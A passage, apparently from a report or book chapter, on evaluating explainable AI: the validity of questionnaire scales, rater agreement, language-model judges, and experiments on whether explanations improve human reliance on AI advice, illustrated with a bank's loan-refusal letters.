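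To check the content of the satisfaction scale, the researchers asked 35 people at a meeting on explainable AI whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary. These specialists found the statements relevant, but their judgments don't show whether users' answers track the quality of an explanation. To test that, the researchers had only eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at the lead author's institute, rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. An average of 42.75 is impossible for eight statements worth at most 5 points each, so the volunteers must have used a longer version or a different scoring. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but this test can't support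 that conclusion.

They also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. This statistic measures whether people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others:

alpha = M / (M − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

Here, M is the number of statements. If the answers rise and fall together, the total varies much more than the separate statements do, and alpha approaches 1. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. But alpha also rises with the length of the questionnaire. With an average correlation of 0.3 between statements, five statements give an alpha of about 0.68 and eighteen give 0.89. Alpha also doesn't show what the statements have in common, so a questionnaire with eighteen versions of "Do you like this?" would have a very high alpha.

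The System Causability Scale, which Holzinger and colleagues introduced in 2020, is meant to measure whether an explanation helps a person understand cause and effect. They modelled it on a widely used usability survey. Respondents rate ten statements from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. Someone who answers 4 to seven statements and 3 to the other three scores 37/50 = 0.74. The lowest possible score is 0.2 and a person who is neutral about every statement scores 0.6, so the score can't be read as a percentage.

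This scale has been validated only in one small pilot study in medicine, according to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024). Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) have since produced an Italian version, described in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*. Fifteen experts reviewed the statements, and the researchers dropped the one about whether most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations. Five students then thought aloud as they answered the remaining nine, which give a score out of 45. Thinking aloud is a good way to find confusing wording, but Attanasio and Mortezapour acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people give similar answers a second time.

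One of the ten statements is that the data included all the relevant known causal factors. A doctor may be able to say which factors are relevant to a medical decision, but a loan applicant usually can't do the same for a loan decision. Neither can tell from an explanation whether the model used a factor that the explanation leaves out.

Wijekoon and colleagues designed a scale, XEQ, to rate a whole conversation with a system rather than a single explanation. It has 18 statements, which thirteen specialists chose from a list of 32, and a maximum of 90 points. The researchers then tested the scale on 238 people, who played either a student using a chatbot to choose courses or someone applying for welfare. Each person saw either a good version of the system or a deliberately bad one. The good versions averaged 71.0 points and the bad ones 58.0. The scale's alpha was 0.956. When 35 of the participants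 answered again four weeks later, their two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.76.

This scale was tested much more thoroughly than the other two, but it separates good from bad less sharply than the paper suggests. Wijekoon and colleagues report a difference of 1.76 standard deviations between the versions, but their t-test implies a difference of about 0.8. The smaller figure fits better with their finding that a simple classifier, given all 18 of a person's answers, could tell which version that person had seen only 63% of the time, when guessing would get 50%.

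The bad versions offered little variety, didn't match what the user wanted or already knew, and did nothing to keep her engaged. They weren't designed to be false, so the test can't show whether a false explanation would lower the score. A true explanation might lower it. Two of the statements are "The experience helped me build trust in the AI system" and "The information presented showed me that the AI system performs well". If the bank honestly told an applicant that her postcode had led to the refusal, she would probably disagree with both, which would lower the bank's score.

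### How many things a questionnaire measures

Factor analysis is a way to find out how many separate qualities lie behind a set of answers. Suppose 500 applicants rate six statements about their letters. People who call the letter clear also tend to say that it was easy to follow and that they understood it. Their ratings of the other three statements, which are about trust, also rise and fall together but are only weakly correlated with the first three. The analysis would find two groups, or factors. Researchers use exploratory analysis to look for groups they haven't specified in advance, and confirmatory analysis to test whether a proposed grouping fits new data. They have to name the factors themselves, and the analysis can't confirm that the names are right.

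*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a scale for rating how understandable a model's inputs are, before anyone has written an explanation. The study recruited 1,440 people online in English-speaking countries, and each rated three of nine inputs from lending, medicine and hiring, including debt, credit score and a "personality score". Half of the participants supplied the data for the exploratory analysis and the other half for the confirmatory one.

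The resulting questionnaire had eight statements for numerical inputs and nine for categories, grouped into two factors: whether people understand what an input is and how it is measured, and whether they see it as a sensible basis for the prediction. In the confirmatory data, the two factors correlated at 0.48 for numerical inputs and 0.71 for categories, and a single-factor model fitted much worse. People evidently distinguish between knowing what a credit score is and thinking that it belongs in the decision.

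The scale records whether people believe they understand an input, and they may be mistaken about something as familiar as a credit score. Rossberg and colleagues didn't test anyone twice, so the scale's stability over time is unknown. They also treated each person's three ratings as if from three people, though the structure barely changed when they repeated the analysis with one rating per person.

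A more awkward problem is that the second factor mixes fairness with understanding. During the design of the scale, a focus group participant suggested asking whether an input was a fair measure and whether it might introduce bias, so that people could flag problematic inputs such as postcodes in mortgage decisions. Rossberg and colleagues decided that this had nothing to do with understanding. Yet one of the three statements in the second factor reads, "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome." An applicant who knows exactly how a postcode can predict missed payments, but objects to its use, would give it a lower score for understandability. A bank may well want to know that applicants object, but not to have those objections recorded as poor understandability.

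### One opinion under several names

Two measures have discriminant validity if they give different results for qualities that are supposed to be different. If scores for satisfaction and understanding always rise and fall together, a study can't report them as two separate findings. Hoffman and Wijekoon instead use the term to mean the ability to tell good explanations from bad ones.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, October 2026) reported an unusually clear failure on this point. In the study, 166 participants compared two kinds of explanation for why a system had called a product review real or fake, a short written account and highlighted words in the review. For each of six reviews, they rated the two against each other on six qualities, from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written account much better).

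| Quality | Average preference | Correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | – |
| Understandability | 1.31 | 0.99 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 0.95 |
| Decision support | 1.20 | 0.93 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 0.88 |
| Low mental effort | 0.83 | 0.35 |

These correlations are between the factors, so they already allow for random noise in the answers to individual questions. The usual test is whether a quality has a stronger link with its own questions than with any other quality. Satisfaction and understandability both failed, because their links with their own questions were 0.87 and 0.84, well below their correlation of 0.99 with each other. Once the researchers knew how satisfied someone was, that person's understandability rating added almost no information. The researchers suggest a halo effect, in which a general impression of the explanation influences every answer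 about it.

Naveed and colleagues nevertheless kept the six qualities separate. They argue that the questions within each quality were consistent and that earlier research treats the qualities as distinct, but they call the differences provisional. Written accounts did better on all six, but five of those results mostly reflect a single preference, and only the result on mental effort is separate. A bank that published satisfaction of 4.4, understanding of 4.3 and trust of 4.2 could mislead its readers in the same way, because the three figures seem to confirm each other. A single figure for overall approval would be more accurate.

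The result doesn't prove that satisfaction and understanding are the same. People may easily understand "Your income is below our minimum" without finding it satisfying. The study compared only two formats, and participants liked one far better, so there was little opportunity for the two ratings to diverge. To separate the two qualities, researchers would need to include some explanations that are clear but incomplete and others that are complete but hard to read.

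### How rarely researchers ask anyone

These questionnaires have weaknesses, but they at least involve people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large research database to see how common it is for papers to do so.

| Stage of the search | Papers |
|---|---|
| Papers on explainable or interpretable AI | 18,254 |
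| Title or abstract has a phrase such as "user interview" | 253 |
| Still on topic after the researchers read them | 237 |
| Tested the explanations with people | 128 |

The paper gives both 253 and 237 as the number of papers that claim human explainability. 253 papers matched the keywords, and 237 remained after the researchers removed 16 reviews, philosophical arguments and other papers that didn't present a method. The 128 papers with human tests are 54% of the 237 and 0.7% of the 18,254.

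The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues read only the papers that matched their keywords and counted all the rest as having no human test. The keywords paired words like "human" or "user" with "evaluation", "test", "interview" and a few other terms, but not "study", so the search would miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". They argue that even a tenfold error would bring the share to just 7%, but they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had evaluated explanations with users. The exact share is uncertain, but by either count most papers that propose a way of explaining AI to people don't test it with people.

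Many of the human tests that Suh and colleagues did find were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Some only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no. Others compared the method with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

Clinical studies recruit real professionals, but usually few of them. In the survey by Gambetti and colleagues, samples were typically below 25 clinicians. Exceptions include one study with 63 clinicians and another with 112 clinicians and developers. If 16 out of 20 doctors say they are satisfied, the share among all such doctors could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. Gambetti and colleagues classify the clinicians' view of the system as positive in 20 of the 31 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. It would be surprising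 if every system were that good. Researchers may be less likely to publish a study of a system that doctors disliked, and doctors may be polite to the people who built it.

### Why institutions rely on expert judgement

Large organisations with ample testing budgets also rely on human judgement. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) requires AI systems to be traceable, which here means that the relevant staff have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology and how its developers made it. The guidebook recommends supporting this with model cards and data cards, in which developers describe a model's purpose, known shortcomings and training data. Testers can count these cards, but they have to talk to the staff to judge whether their understanding is sufficient.

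The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as "not yet comprehensive or mature". It also expects machine-learning systems to need new reliability measures, because the timing and size of their errors are unpredictable. Until better measures exist, a test team that has to report on a system can either use a metric of doubtful validity or ask experienced people what they saw.

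Expert judgement can, however, identify potentially harmful decisions that a measure based on the final diagnosis would miss. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 medical cases from two hospital sources and a public benchmark to AI systems stage by stage. At each stage, the system saw only the evidence available by then and decided on tests, treatment and whether the patient could go home. In the cases from a Chinese teaching hospital, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. The figures for the other two sources were 76.2% and 39.6%.

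Most of the failures were urgent actions the system omitted or diagnoses it settled on too early. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to know what a competent doctor would have done for that patient at that stage. The rubrics physicians wrote for each disease supplied some of that knowledge. Reviewers rated decisions rather than explanations, but a senior lender could review the reasons in loan files similarly. She might notice that a letter cites a short credit history for someone who moved to the country last year, a circumstance nobody thought to put on a checklist.

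Designers can also learn from open-ended comments what to change, which they couldn't learn from an average rating alone. In one of the diabetes studies that Gambetti and colleagues review, practitioners found charts of feature attributions informative but too complex. They preferred bar charts with data on comparable patients and suggestions they could act on.

### Persuasive explanations and disagreeing raters

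The written explanations in the study by Naveed and colleagues show how easily an explanation can earn high ratings merely by sounding convincing. The researchers interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews and turned their cues into instructions for a language model. The model judged each review itself and gave reasons based on those cues. A second instruction called for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". Participants rated the results as more satisfying and trustworthy than the highlighted words, and one praised the "rational and in-depth explanation for the decision made".

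Naveed and colleagues state that they didn't assess faithfulness, so the written accounts may or may not have been true. The ratings would probably have been just as high either way, because the researchers built the accounts from reasons that people already found convincing.

Experts are harder to fool about their own subject, but they disagree with each other. To see how much, suppose two senior lenders each review the same 100 refusal letters:

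| | Second lender: adequate | Second lender: inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| **First lender: adequate** | 82 | 8 |
| **First lender: inadequate** | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 letters, which sounds good. But each of them passes 90% of the letters, so even if they had picked at random they would both have passed 81% and both have failed 1%, for an agreement of 82%. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

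That level of agreement is barely above chance. Each lender flagged ten letters as inadequate, but they agreed on only two. If the bank rewrote every letter that one lender flagged, it would be changing eight that the other had not flagged.

A rubric can improve agreement by replacing a vague question with narrower ones. Lenders are more likely to agree on "Could the applicant tell which figure to check?" than on "Is this a good explanation?", which each lender would judge by her own standards. If the two lenders used such a rubric and now flagged eight of the same ten letters, kappa would rise to 0.78. Agreement still wouldn't show that the rubric contained the right questions, so space for comments would help catch faults it doesn't cover.

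Raters should also work separately before they compare notes. If they discuss each letter first, the junior lender may adopt the senior one's view, and their agreement will then mean very little. In the study by Chen and colleagues, three annotators with clinical backgrounds independently scored each decision in a sample of runs, from 0 to 2 for clinical validity and from 0 to 3 for potential harm, without knowing which system had made it. Three senior physicians then settled the decisions on which the scores differed most. This step gives every decision a final score, but a study should also publish its agreement figures from before it, because the original disagreement is informative.

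The annotators knew each patient's eventual diagnosis, which creates a risk of hindsight bias. For example, a lender who knows that an applicant later went bankrupt will find the reasons for refusing her more convincing. Chen and colleagues tried to limit this bias by scoring each decision on the evidence available when the system made it.

None of these precautions helps if the raters lack the relevant facts. To judge whether a letter is true, they need to see how the estimate changed when the auditor altered the postcode. An expert who sees that result next to the letter can recognise an explanation that is persuasive but false. Otherwise, experts can judge only whether the letter is plausible, even if ten of them agree perfectly.

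### Language models as judges

Expert time is expensive, so many organisations now have a language model do the rating. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners, three of whom had worked on similar tasks but not on explanations. Those in industry said they almost always defaulted to automated judges for open-ended text because they needed results quickly and human ratings were often impractical. The academics were more willing to collect human ratings for a small part of the data and compare them with the automated scores.

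The practitioners found the scores hard to interpret. One said that "the most important issue is making sense of the score", and wanted the system to show how it reached it. A low score may mean that the explanation is faulty or that the judge made a mistake. For example, one measure for explanations of images turns each claim into a question and has a second model check it against the picture. If the second model misreads the picture, a correct explanation loses points. Another practitioner trusted a score if it matched their own judgement. That is a reasonable spot check, but it won't catch an explanation that fools both the person and the judge.

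Hossain and colleagues built a tool that displays the spread of several scores and lets the user open individual cases to see the evidence behind them. In a trial, 16 researchers and practitioners found more potentially faulty examples with the tool than with a plain table, though some preferred the table for examining single cases.

There is little direct evidence on how well language models judge explanations. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared people with GPT-4o and a small Mistral model. The judges read explanations of how a classifier had told two species of iris apart, then predicted the species themselves and rated statements such as "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process". The paper concluded that the models were effective at the subjective ratings but not ready to replace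 people. Both models are now old, and classifying irises from four measurements is very different from assessing a loan application. It is also unclear what a model's trust rating means, since it is at best a prediction of the rating a human reader would give.

Newer models still differ from experts on potential harm, the criterion that matters most. Chen and colleagues used a language model to score every decision in their study, and its scores differed from the clinicians' more on harm than on any other criterion. A second model cannot resolve this disagreement, because in the citation tests described earlier, two leading models agreed closely with each other but only moderately with human labels.

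Chen and colleagues therefore used the clinicians' scores on a sample to correct the overall rates, and a bank could do something similar. Suppose a language model reviews 1,000 refusal letters and fails 100 of them. Human experts then check all 100 failures and a random 100 of the 900 letters that passed. They find 70 inadequate letters among the failures and 10 in the sample of passed letters. The estimated total is 70 + 900 × 0.10 = 160 inadequate letters, or 16% instead of the model's 10%. The correction doesn't identify the remaining inadequate letters, about 80 of which would be among the 800 that nobody has read.

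## Measuring whether explanations improve decisions

The loan officer sees the same two reasons as the applicant, and the bank hopes these reasons help her decide better. Officers' ratings of explanations can't establish that, because an officer may like an explanation and still confirm a wrongful refusal. The direct test is an experiment in which officers decide loan applications for which the researcher already knows the right decision. The researcher varies what the screen shows and counts correct decisions.

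### Separating the explanation from the recommendation

The experiment needs at least three groups: officers who work alone, officers who see the system's recommendation, and officers who see the recommendation with an explanation. To find the effect of the explanation, the researcher compares the officers who saw it with those who saw only the recommendation. Comparing the officers who saw the explanation with those who worked alone mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the recommendation, because a good recommendation helps even without an explanation.

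*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a study can overstate the benefit of explanations if it doesn't test the AI's answer alone. In the experiment, 100 people tried to work out the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. People working alone solved 24.6%. Four other groups saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities for each option. These groups solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference among them. Comparing only the unaided group with the written-explanation group would have shown a gain of about 32 percentage points, which readers would probably have credited to the explanations.

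Each group had only 20 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from explanations. The AI's own accuracy is also worth reporting. Cohen and colleagues chose puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time, and even the best group did no better than someone who copied every AI answer would have.

In another experiment, the same 27 people answered at each stage, and their accuracy was 37.0% before any advice, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation. This design removes differences between groups, but people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it again, which would hide some of the explanation's effect.

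A bank would find it harder than a puzzle researcher to establish the right answers. It learns whether approved applicants repay, but never whether those it refused would have. A test can use past approved loans, but these are probably safer than the applications officers find difficult. Planting errors in applications, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, gives clearer answers but tests only whether officers notice that kind of error.

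### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) points out that many studies have tried to infer appropriate reliance from the accuracy of a single final decision or from people's trust in the system. Neither measure shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

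Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments and describe a better measure, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The officer records her own judgement, sees the advice, and then makes a final decision. The researcher calculates two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where her first judgement was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
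- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where her first judgement was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

The calculation excludes cases where the advice matched her first judgement, because she would probably have made the same decision without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) treats the two rates as separate dimensions because an explanation can improve one and worsen the other.

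Suppose the bank's officers disagree with the system at first in 60 test cases. The system is right in 40 of them and the officers are right in 20. The bank runs the test with the recommendation alone and then, with comparable officers and the same mix of cases, adds explanations:

| | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 30 of 40 (75%) | 35 of 40 (87.5%) |
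| Kept a correct judgement against wrong advice | 8 of 20 (40%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Correct final decisions | 38 of 60 | 38 of 60 |
| Final decisions that agree with the system | 42 of 60 | 52 of 60 |

With explanations, officers accepted the system's advice ten more times, but the accuracy of their decisions did not change. Measuring agreement alone would make the explanations look successful, even though officers accepted 17 of the system's 20 mistakes, up from 12 without explanations.

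Comparing the officers' decisions with random overrides shows how well they chose which cases to override. Without explanations, they overrode the system 18 times. Picking those 18 cases at random would have given about 34 correct decisions, and the officers made four more than that. With explanations, they overrode it eight times. Random picks would have given about 37.3 correct decisions, and the officers improved on that by less than one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalises this kind of distinction. It separates the loss from following an AI too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to tell cases apart, using a perfectly rational decision-maker as the benchmark.

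How often people agree with an AI shows very little about how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow its advice two-thirds of the time. They are right in every case if they override only the AI's mistakes, but in just a third of cases if they override only its correct advice.

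The effect of explanations on accuracy also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose the officers behave as in the table, but face 600 disagreements in which the system is right 480 times. Explanations would then raise the number of correct decisions from 408 to 438. If the system were right only 320 times, explanations would lower the number from 352 to 322. A bank that reports only an accuracy gain may therefore see it become a loss when its model gets worse, which is when it most needs officers to catch mistakes.

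Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 experiments used the two-part measure and 16 reported plain accuracy. Twenty of the experiments relied on lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks outside their expertise. Results from these participants may not apply to experienced loan officers.

### The average benefit is small

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 experiments from 27 articles. In every experiment, participants chose between two options, such as whether a review was genuine or fake. The meta-analysis expresses each effect in standard deviations so that experiments with different tasks can be compared.

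| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanation, compared with no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanation, compared with advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

An effect of 0.09 is hard to notice in a typical experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. With that much variation, the effect of 0.09 would be about one percentage point, and the effect of 0.52 would be about six. The two effects come from different sets of experiments, so the difference between them isn't the exact contribution of the advice, but most of the benefit evidently comes from the advice and not from its explanation.

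Even the one point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Often, researchers didn't fully report how they assigned people to groups, excluded participants afterwards, or didn't fix an analysis plan in advance. The added benefit of explanations was 0.05 in experiments with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The low-risk figure was not significantly different from zero. When Haag left out the high-risk experiments, the overall effect fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

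Only four of the 33 experiments had a high risk of bias, so the figure of 0.28 rests on little evidence. The same pattern didn't appear in the comparison with no support. There, the effect was larger in low-risk experiments than in those with some concerns about bias (0.62 and 0.37), though that difference could be due to chance. A test found no sign of selective publication. A cautious reading is that explanations improve accuracy on tasks like these slightly, if at all.

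The effects of the different types of explanation were too uncertain to rank. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07, and counterfactuals (descriptions of changes that would alter the output) −0.02. Haag suggests that how well the form of an explanation fits the task matters more than its type.

Explanations can help a lot in some cases even when their average effect is near zero. When Cohen and colleagues replaced the puzzles with logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, people who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right. Those who also saw an explanation from a language model got 72.5% right, well above the AI's 60%. They followed correct answers more often (89.2%, compared with 62.5%) and also corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5%, compared with 27.5%). The explanations made people better at telling good advice from bad, which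 is what a bank should hope for.

One plausible reason is that a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check than a logical argument, which a reader can compare line by line with the question. If so, "repayments of €900 are 45% of an income of €2,000" should help a loan officer more than "short credit history", because she can compare the figures with the payslip and the credit report. But each group again had only 20 people. Explanations written by experts also raised accuracy to just 55.5%, so a checkable argument may not be enough.

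Specialists can also benefit from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI advice alone and 82.7% when the advice came with explanations. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Haag excluded experiments like this one, in which the same people worked under several conditions, because practice in one condition can carry over to the next.

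### Clinicians and lay people

On 4 August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study led by Orson Xu of Columbia University on AI advice about skin disease. It had nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care physicians, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI. Lay people judged from pictures whether moles were cancerous, while clinicians had the harder task of listing the diseases that might explain a skin condition. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, describes four kinds of support: a prediction with a confidence level, similar images, a heatmap, and a language model's explanation in plain words.

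All four made lay people more accurate, mainly because they recognised more harmless moles. But they improved largely by deferring to the AI. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that the language model's explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. These were the largest gain and the largest loss from any kind of explanation.

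If these figures are percentage points from the same baseline, the explanations help on average only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the study's senior researchers, told Zewe that people lost more when the model was wrong than they gained when it was right, and that they benefited overall because the models were very good. The average gain therefore depended on how good the AI was, as in the loan example with 600 disagreements. Lay people also felt more confident in their wrong answers when a language model explained the prediction, and they found vague explanations more convincing.

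Clinicians behaved differently from lay people. Wrong advice didn't reduce their accuracy, and they did best with the prediction alone. Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the explanation against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

Because the two groups had different tasks, their results don't isolate the effect of expertise. Two other findings support Xu's interpretation better. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did on the same task. Physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis, especially if it came with a language model's explanation.

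That effect of order creates a problem for the two-part reliance measure, because asking people to record a first judgement may itself help them resist bad advice. If the officer's normal screen shows "refuse" as soon as she opens a file, an experiment that asks for her view first will probably overestimate how well she resists bad advice at work. The bank could solve this by asking for her view first in normal work too, which would also supply the data for the measure.

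### More agreement without better judgement

Two other experiments from 2026 examined whether people use explanations to judge the advice or simply accept it more often. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older language model, either alone or with an explanation the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

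Accuracy didn't differ significantly among the four versions, although the researchers had expected persuasive explanations to reduce it. Reliance increased most clearly with neutral explanations and seemed to level off when the language became extreme, whereas the researchers had expected it to rise with persuasiveness. A bank therefore can't prevent extra reliance just by keeping its explanations neutral.

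Much of the increase occurred when the AI was wrong, which helps explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often didn't make people more accurate. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the finding needs confirmation. In another unplanned analysis, 30.0% of participants outperformed the AI when they saw only its predictions, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% in the two persuasive conditions, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

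Explanations also take time. People took much longer to decide after reading extremely persuasive explanations. The measured times exclude most of the reading, because timing began only after the whole text had appeared. A bank testing explanations on its officers should start timing when the officer opens the file.

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave advice that was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. Half of each group received written explanations.

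| Correct decisions | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues report these gains of 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points as increases in appropriate reliance, but their measure is the share of final decisions that were correct. Because they didn't record a first judgement, they can't tell whether anyone switched to good advice or held out against bad advice.

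When the AI was right, people followed its advice more often with explanations (74.6%) than without them (69.9%). When it was wrong, they overrode it in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. The explanations made people agree more often with an AI that was usually right, but there was no sign that they helped people spot its mistakes.

Every group would have been more accurate if it had accepted all of the advice, which would have given 75% accuracy. If accuracy were the only goal, the best design for this task would be to remove the human decision. A bank that keeps an officer in the process to catch the system's mistakes needs to know how many she catches, even if her other overrides lower overall accuracy.

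More worryingly, when the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement was no sign that the AI was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them had no effect. A loan screen that displays "credit risk: refuse" next to "affordability: refuse" could mislead people in the same way, even if both verdicts depend on the same incorrect debt figure.

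### Feeling helped and being helped

People's impressions of an explanation can improve without any gain in performance. In the staged puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation. Accuracy rose after the answer but not after the explanation. On the logic questions, however, the written explanations received the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust and also led to the most correct answers. Because high ratings can occur with or without better performance, the bank has to measure performance as well.

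Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, more directly compared how predictable people found a program with how well they could predict it. They showed 200 people 20 examples of a program classifying restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Participants then predicted how it would classify new sentences and rated statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." The correlation between these ratings and the number of correct predictions was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero.

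Different changes to the program affected the two measures. People found the program more predictable when explanations used highlighted words than when they used bar charts, but the format had no significant effect on their predictions. Adding randomness to the program made their predictions worse, as it should, but didn't make the program seem less predictable. A bank that relied on questionnaires could therefore choose a format that only feels informative and fail to notice that its system had become erratic.

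Unfaithful explanations can't be the cause, because the program added up a score for each word and the explanations showed the size of those scores. However, they didn't show whether each word counted for or against a positive verdict. Including that might have improved people's predictions.

In a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and accounted for trust and other factors, people who found the program more predictable did make somewhat better predictions. Higher trust was associated with worse predictions. Schuff and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure both perceived and actual predictability, which is sensible as long as nobody reports perceived predictability as evidence of actual predictability.

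Questionnaires are better at predicting whether people will follow advice. Sun found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they agreed with its recommendations, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. But in the loan example, agreement rose while the officers caught fewer mistakes, so even a perfect prediction of agreement wouldn't show that an explanation had helped.

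### When accuracy is the wrong test

An explanation may have a purpose other than making a bank's officers more accurate. It may help an applicant appeal, help an engineer find a fault or fulfil the bank's legal duty. An applicant reads a refusal letter after the decision has been made, so an experiment on officers can't show whether the letter helped her.

The objection is correct for those purposes, but the bank can measure a separate outcome for each. For appeals, the outcome is the share of wrongly refused applicants who find the mistake and get it corrected. The bank could test two letters on volunteers with fictional finances, half of whom have a false debt on file. Suppose 30 of 100 affected volunteers find the false debt after reading a letter that cites "high debt relative to income", while 80 of 100 find it after reading a letter that lists each debt. The second letter is much better,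 even if it has no effect on any officer's decision. The bank should also count groundless appeals from the other volunteers, since a letter that makes everyone appeal would catch every mistake but give the bank many groundless appeals to review.

For debugging, the outcomes to measure are how many faults engineers find, how long they take and how many false alarms they raise. The bank could plant faults, such as a hidden dependence on the postcode, in copies of its model and give explanations to only half of the engineers. Both halves should have the same access to the model. Otherwise the test would repeat the mistake of comparing explained advice with no advice. A list of forty attributions might help engineers a lot, even though it would be useless to the applicant.

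The outcome to measure for a legal notice depends on the rule that requires it. The US rule on refusal letters requires accurate reasons, so the main test is whether the stated reasons match the factors behind the model's decision. The bank could also ask applicants to explain in their own words what counted against them. A true and specific notice can meet the legal duty even if it doesn't improve anyone's decisions.

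Haag acknowledges that accuracy leaves out other possible benefits, including quicker decisions, less mental effort and long-term learning. The meta-analysis also excluded experiments in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, so it can't show whether officers learn from explanations over months of work.

The bank still needs the two reliance rates before it can justify showing the officer an explanation to help her check the system. The same explanation could help an applicant appeal and make an officer defer more to the system. If tests showed both effects, the bank could send the explanation to the applicant but hide it from the officer until she had recorded her own decision.

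## Composite scores and scorecards

By now the bank could have a faithfulness score for its explanations, ratings of their clarity, a completeness score for its audit trail and two reliance rates for its officers. A manager choosing between two suppliers will probably ask for one number. A composite score combines several measurements into a single number. A scorecard is a form for collecting the measurements, usually with a total at the bottom.

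### Four steps to one number

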